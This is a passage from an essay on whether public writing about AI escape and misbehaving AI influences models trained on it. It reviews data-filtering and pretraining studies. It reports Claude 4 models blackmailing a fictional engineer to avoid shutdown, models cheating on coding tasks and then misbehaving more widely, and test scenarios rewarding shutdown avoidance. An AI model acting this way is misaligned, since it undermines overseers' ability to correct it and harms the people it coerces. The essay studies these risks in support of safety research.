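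According to the post, privacy would also weaken the field, because researchers outside the main organisations would not hear about the newest threats, and the organisations would lose the corrections and additions that forum readers supply. The author concludes that most discussion can stay public, but that people should write privately about risks that nobody has discussed in public, that are far from obvious (for example, because only a specialist would recognise them), or that would be especially horrific.

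The rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow well from the experiment. Publishing a new and non-obvious route is dangerous mainly because it conveys knowledge. Hu and colleagues studied tendencies, using documents that repeated a few simple claims about a familiar behaviour. If tendencies are the problem, another story about an AI that tricks its way out could matter as much as a specialist's discovery, because it adds to a pattern the model has already seen many times. The author calls for experiments on more obscure threats, which would help show whether novelty matters.

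A common reply to proposals like this is that an AI capable of taking over the world could work out the routes for itself. That answers the worry that descriptions would give such an AI knowledge it lacks. The reply is weaker for an AI that could use a route but not invent one, or that has only a few chances before someone notices. It also doesn't answer the worry that descriptions could make an AI more inclined to escape, since an AI that can find a way out may not want to use it. People who make this reply sometimes add that a little text won't change what a strongly motivated AI wants. They may be right, but the text could influence those motives earlier, while training is still shaping them.

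### Larger experiments on tendencies

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner wrote about the wider worry that an AI could behave badly partly because its training data describes AI systems behaving badly. Turner has said this idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

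Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behavior. They trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

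All four then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one, and the bad one was always tempting, for instance because it would help the AI avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the rest to see whether any effect would spread to situations that the documents did not cover. These are the shares of bad choices:

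| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced bad choices by 14 points on the covered questions and 18 on the others, which is good evidence that ordinary public text has some influence. Adding more bad examples, equivalent to nearly three million posts of 1,500 words, increased bad choices by only six points on the covered questions and had no effect on the others.

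These figures also give a rough estimate of a single post's effect. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the main stage of training, or some 23 million posts of that length. If they all contributed equally to the 14 points, each contributed less than a millionth of a percentage point. Some texts surely matter more than others, and much of what the filter removed was probably harmless. But an author could write about escape for a whole career without measurably changing a model's tendencies. A rule against such writing could change them if everybody followed it, but it would have to cover journalists, filmmakers and novelists as well as researchers.

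After later training, the model that had read the extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model out of a behaviour it has learned to recognise. But when they added such text only near the end of the raw model's training, some of the increase in bad choices persisted. So timing seems to matter, and an author can't control when a company trains its model on a post.

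The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained with them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one initially trained only on ordinary text. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it. An author who describes an escape route could likewise include an AI that notices the route and reports it. Nobody has shown that one such ending helps, but adding it takes very little effort.

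Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting. Their models could not carry out the long tasks on which misbehaviour would be most worrying, and the team could afford to train each kind of model only once. The team also did not try some of the later training that leading companies now use.

### What Anthropic blames and what it changed

In May 2026 Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for the behavior of its Claude 4 models, Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In an earlier test, the models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so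 they acted on what they had learned about AI systems from the text they were first trained on, most likely from science fiction.

Part of the evidence is that Claude behaved worse in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was playing a generic AI character. Anthropic then left the science fiction in and trained models on added documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems, few if any of which concerned blackmail. With a large, well-made set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through further training.

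The added stories evidently helped, but that doesn't prove that the earlier science fiction caused the problem. To show that, the researchers would have had to train a model without it. Tice and colleagues did something close to this with much smaller models, and their result makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible.

Safety research may influence models too. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers saw signs that earlier alignment papers had influenced the models' behaviour in some of the tests. They also found that telling a model that cheating was acceptable during training largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. They suggest that the model had learned from the text it was trained on that cheating goes with being a bad AI. If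 they are right, a text can do harm by linking one behaviour to a whole character, and publishing "AIs that find a hole in the box are plotting against us" would be worse than publishing a dry report of the hole.

Most published stories about boxed AI are about systems far more capable than any person. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may become much worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written much more negatively about superhuman AI. If he is right, experiments on today's models could underestimate the effect on the systems that people most want to box.

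### What nobody has tested

None of these studies measured the effect of escape descriptions specifically. Hu and colleagues used text about reward hacking. Tice and colleagues used a mixture of topics, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, and did not separate out escape. Kutasov and colleagues tested blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. The results make it plausible that many descriptions of escaping AI would raise a model's tendency to escape, but they don't show how much, and they provide almost no evidence about the effect of a detailed description of one route.

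A direct test would have to measure knowledge and tendencies separately. Researchers could train one copy of a model on stories in which an AI escapes, with no technical detail, another on descriptions of an obsolete flaw in which no AI wants to use it, and a third on documents about neither. They could then put each copy in a harmless box with that flaw. If the technical descriptions made a copy better at getting out when asked, they had supplied knowledge. If the copy trained on the stories tried to leave without being asked, the stories had changed its tendencies.

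### Filtering the training data

Developers can leave a text out of their models' training data while people go on reading it. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Beren Millidge proposed doing this with documents that could teach a model about its own workings or about methods for detecting and stopping misaligned AI. The crudest version of his proposal would drop LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the main collection of machine-learning papers. *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes a similar case for excluding dangerous technical knowledge, with examples from cybersecurity.

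Filtering training data seems to limit a model's knowledge better than it improves the model's tendencies. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which careful filtering left models knowing very little about particular technical subjects. They think it may still be worthwhile to filter texts such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being watched. But adding good examples improved tendencies far more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

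Two papers from the summer of 2026 explain why filtering training data might not prevent an unsafe tendency. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that making every document safe is not enough, because a model can combine harmless things it has read into unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting regular comments about safety into the training text. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models became misaligned when trained on records of AI agents instructed to misbehave, even though researchers had first removed the harmful actions. This result may not apply to forum posts, which are people's writing about AI rather than records of agents told to misbehave. But it suggests that deleting the sentence in which an AI escapes might leave much of a story's influence intact.

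Filtering also hinders safety research. A model that has never read about containment would be less useful for designing it and less able to explain the risks to policymakers. A company could avoid some of this by training separate models, giving the literature to the one that helps its engineers and withholding it from the one it plans to test in a box. Filtering is more useful for a boxed AI, because without an internet connection it can't look up what its developers left out.

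Authors who don't want to rely on developers have suggested restrictions of their own. After reading the post on threat models, someone set out to check whether the software behind several AI safety forums could show chosen posts only to logged-in users. Another forum user proposed publishing stories about murderous chatbots only as compressed files or in a simple cipher. Such measures might keep a text from an automated collector that takes whatever is easiest to read, but they would hardly stop a person, or an AI agent with a web browser, who wanted it. They suit an author who fears adding to the mass of stories about bad AI, but would offer almost no protection if the text described an unfixed flaw in a real product.
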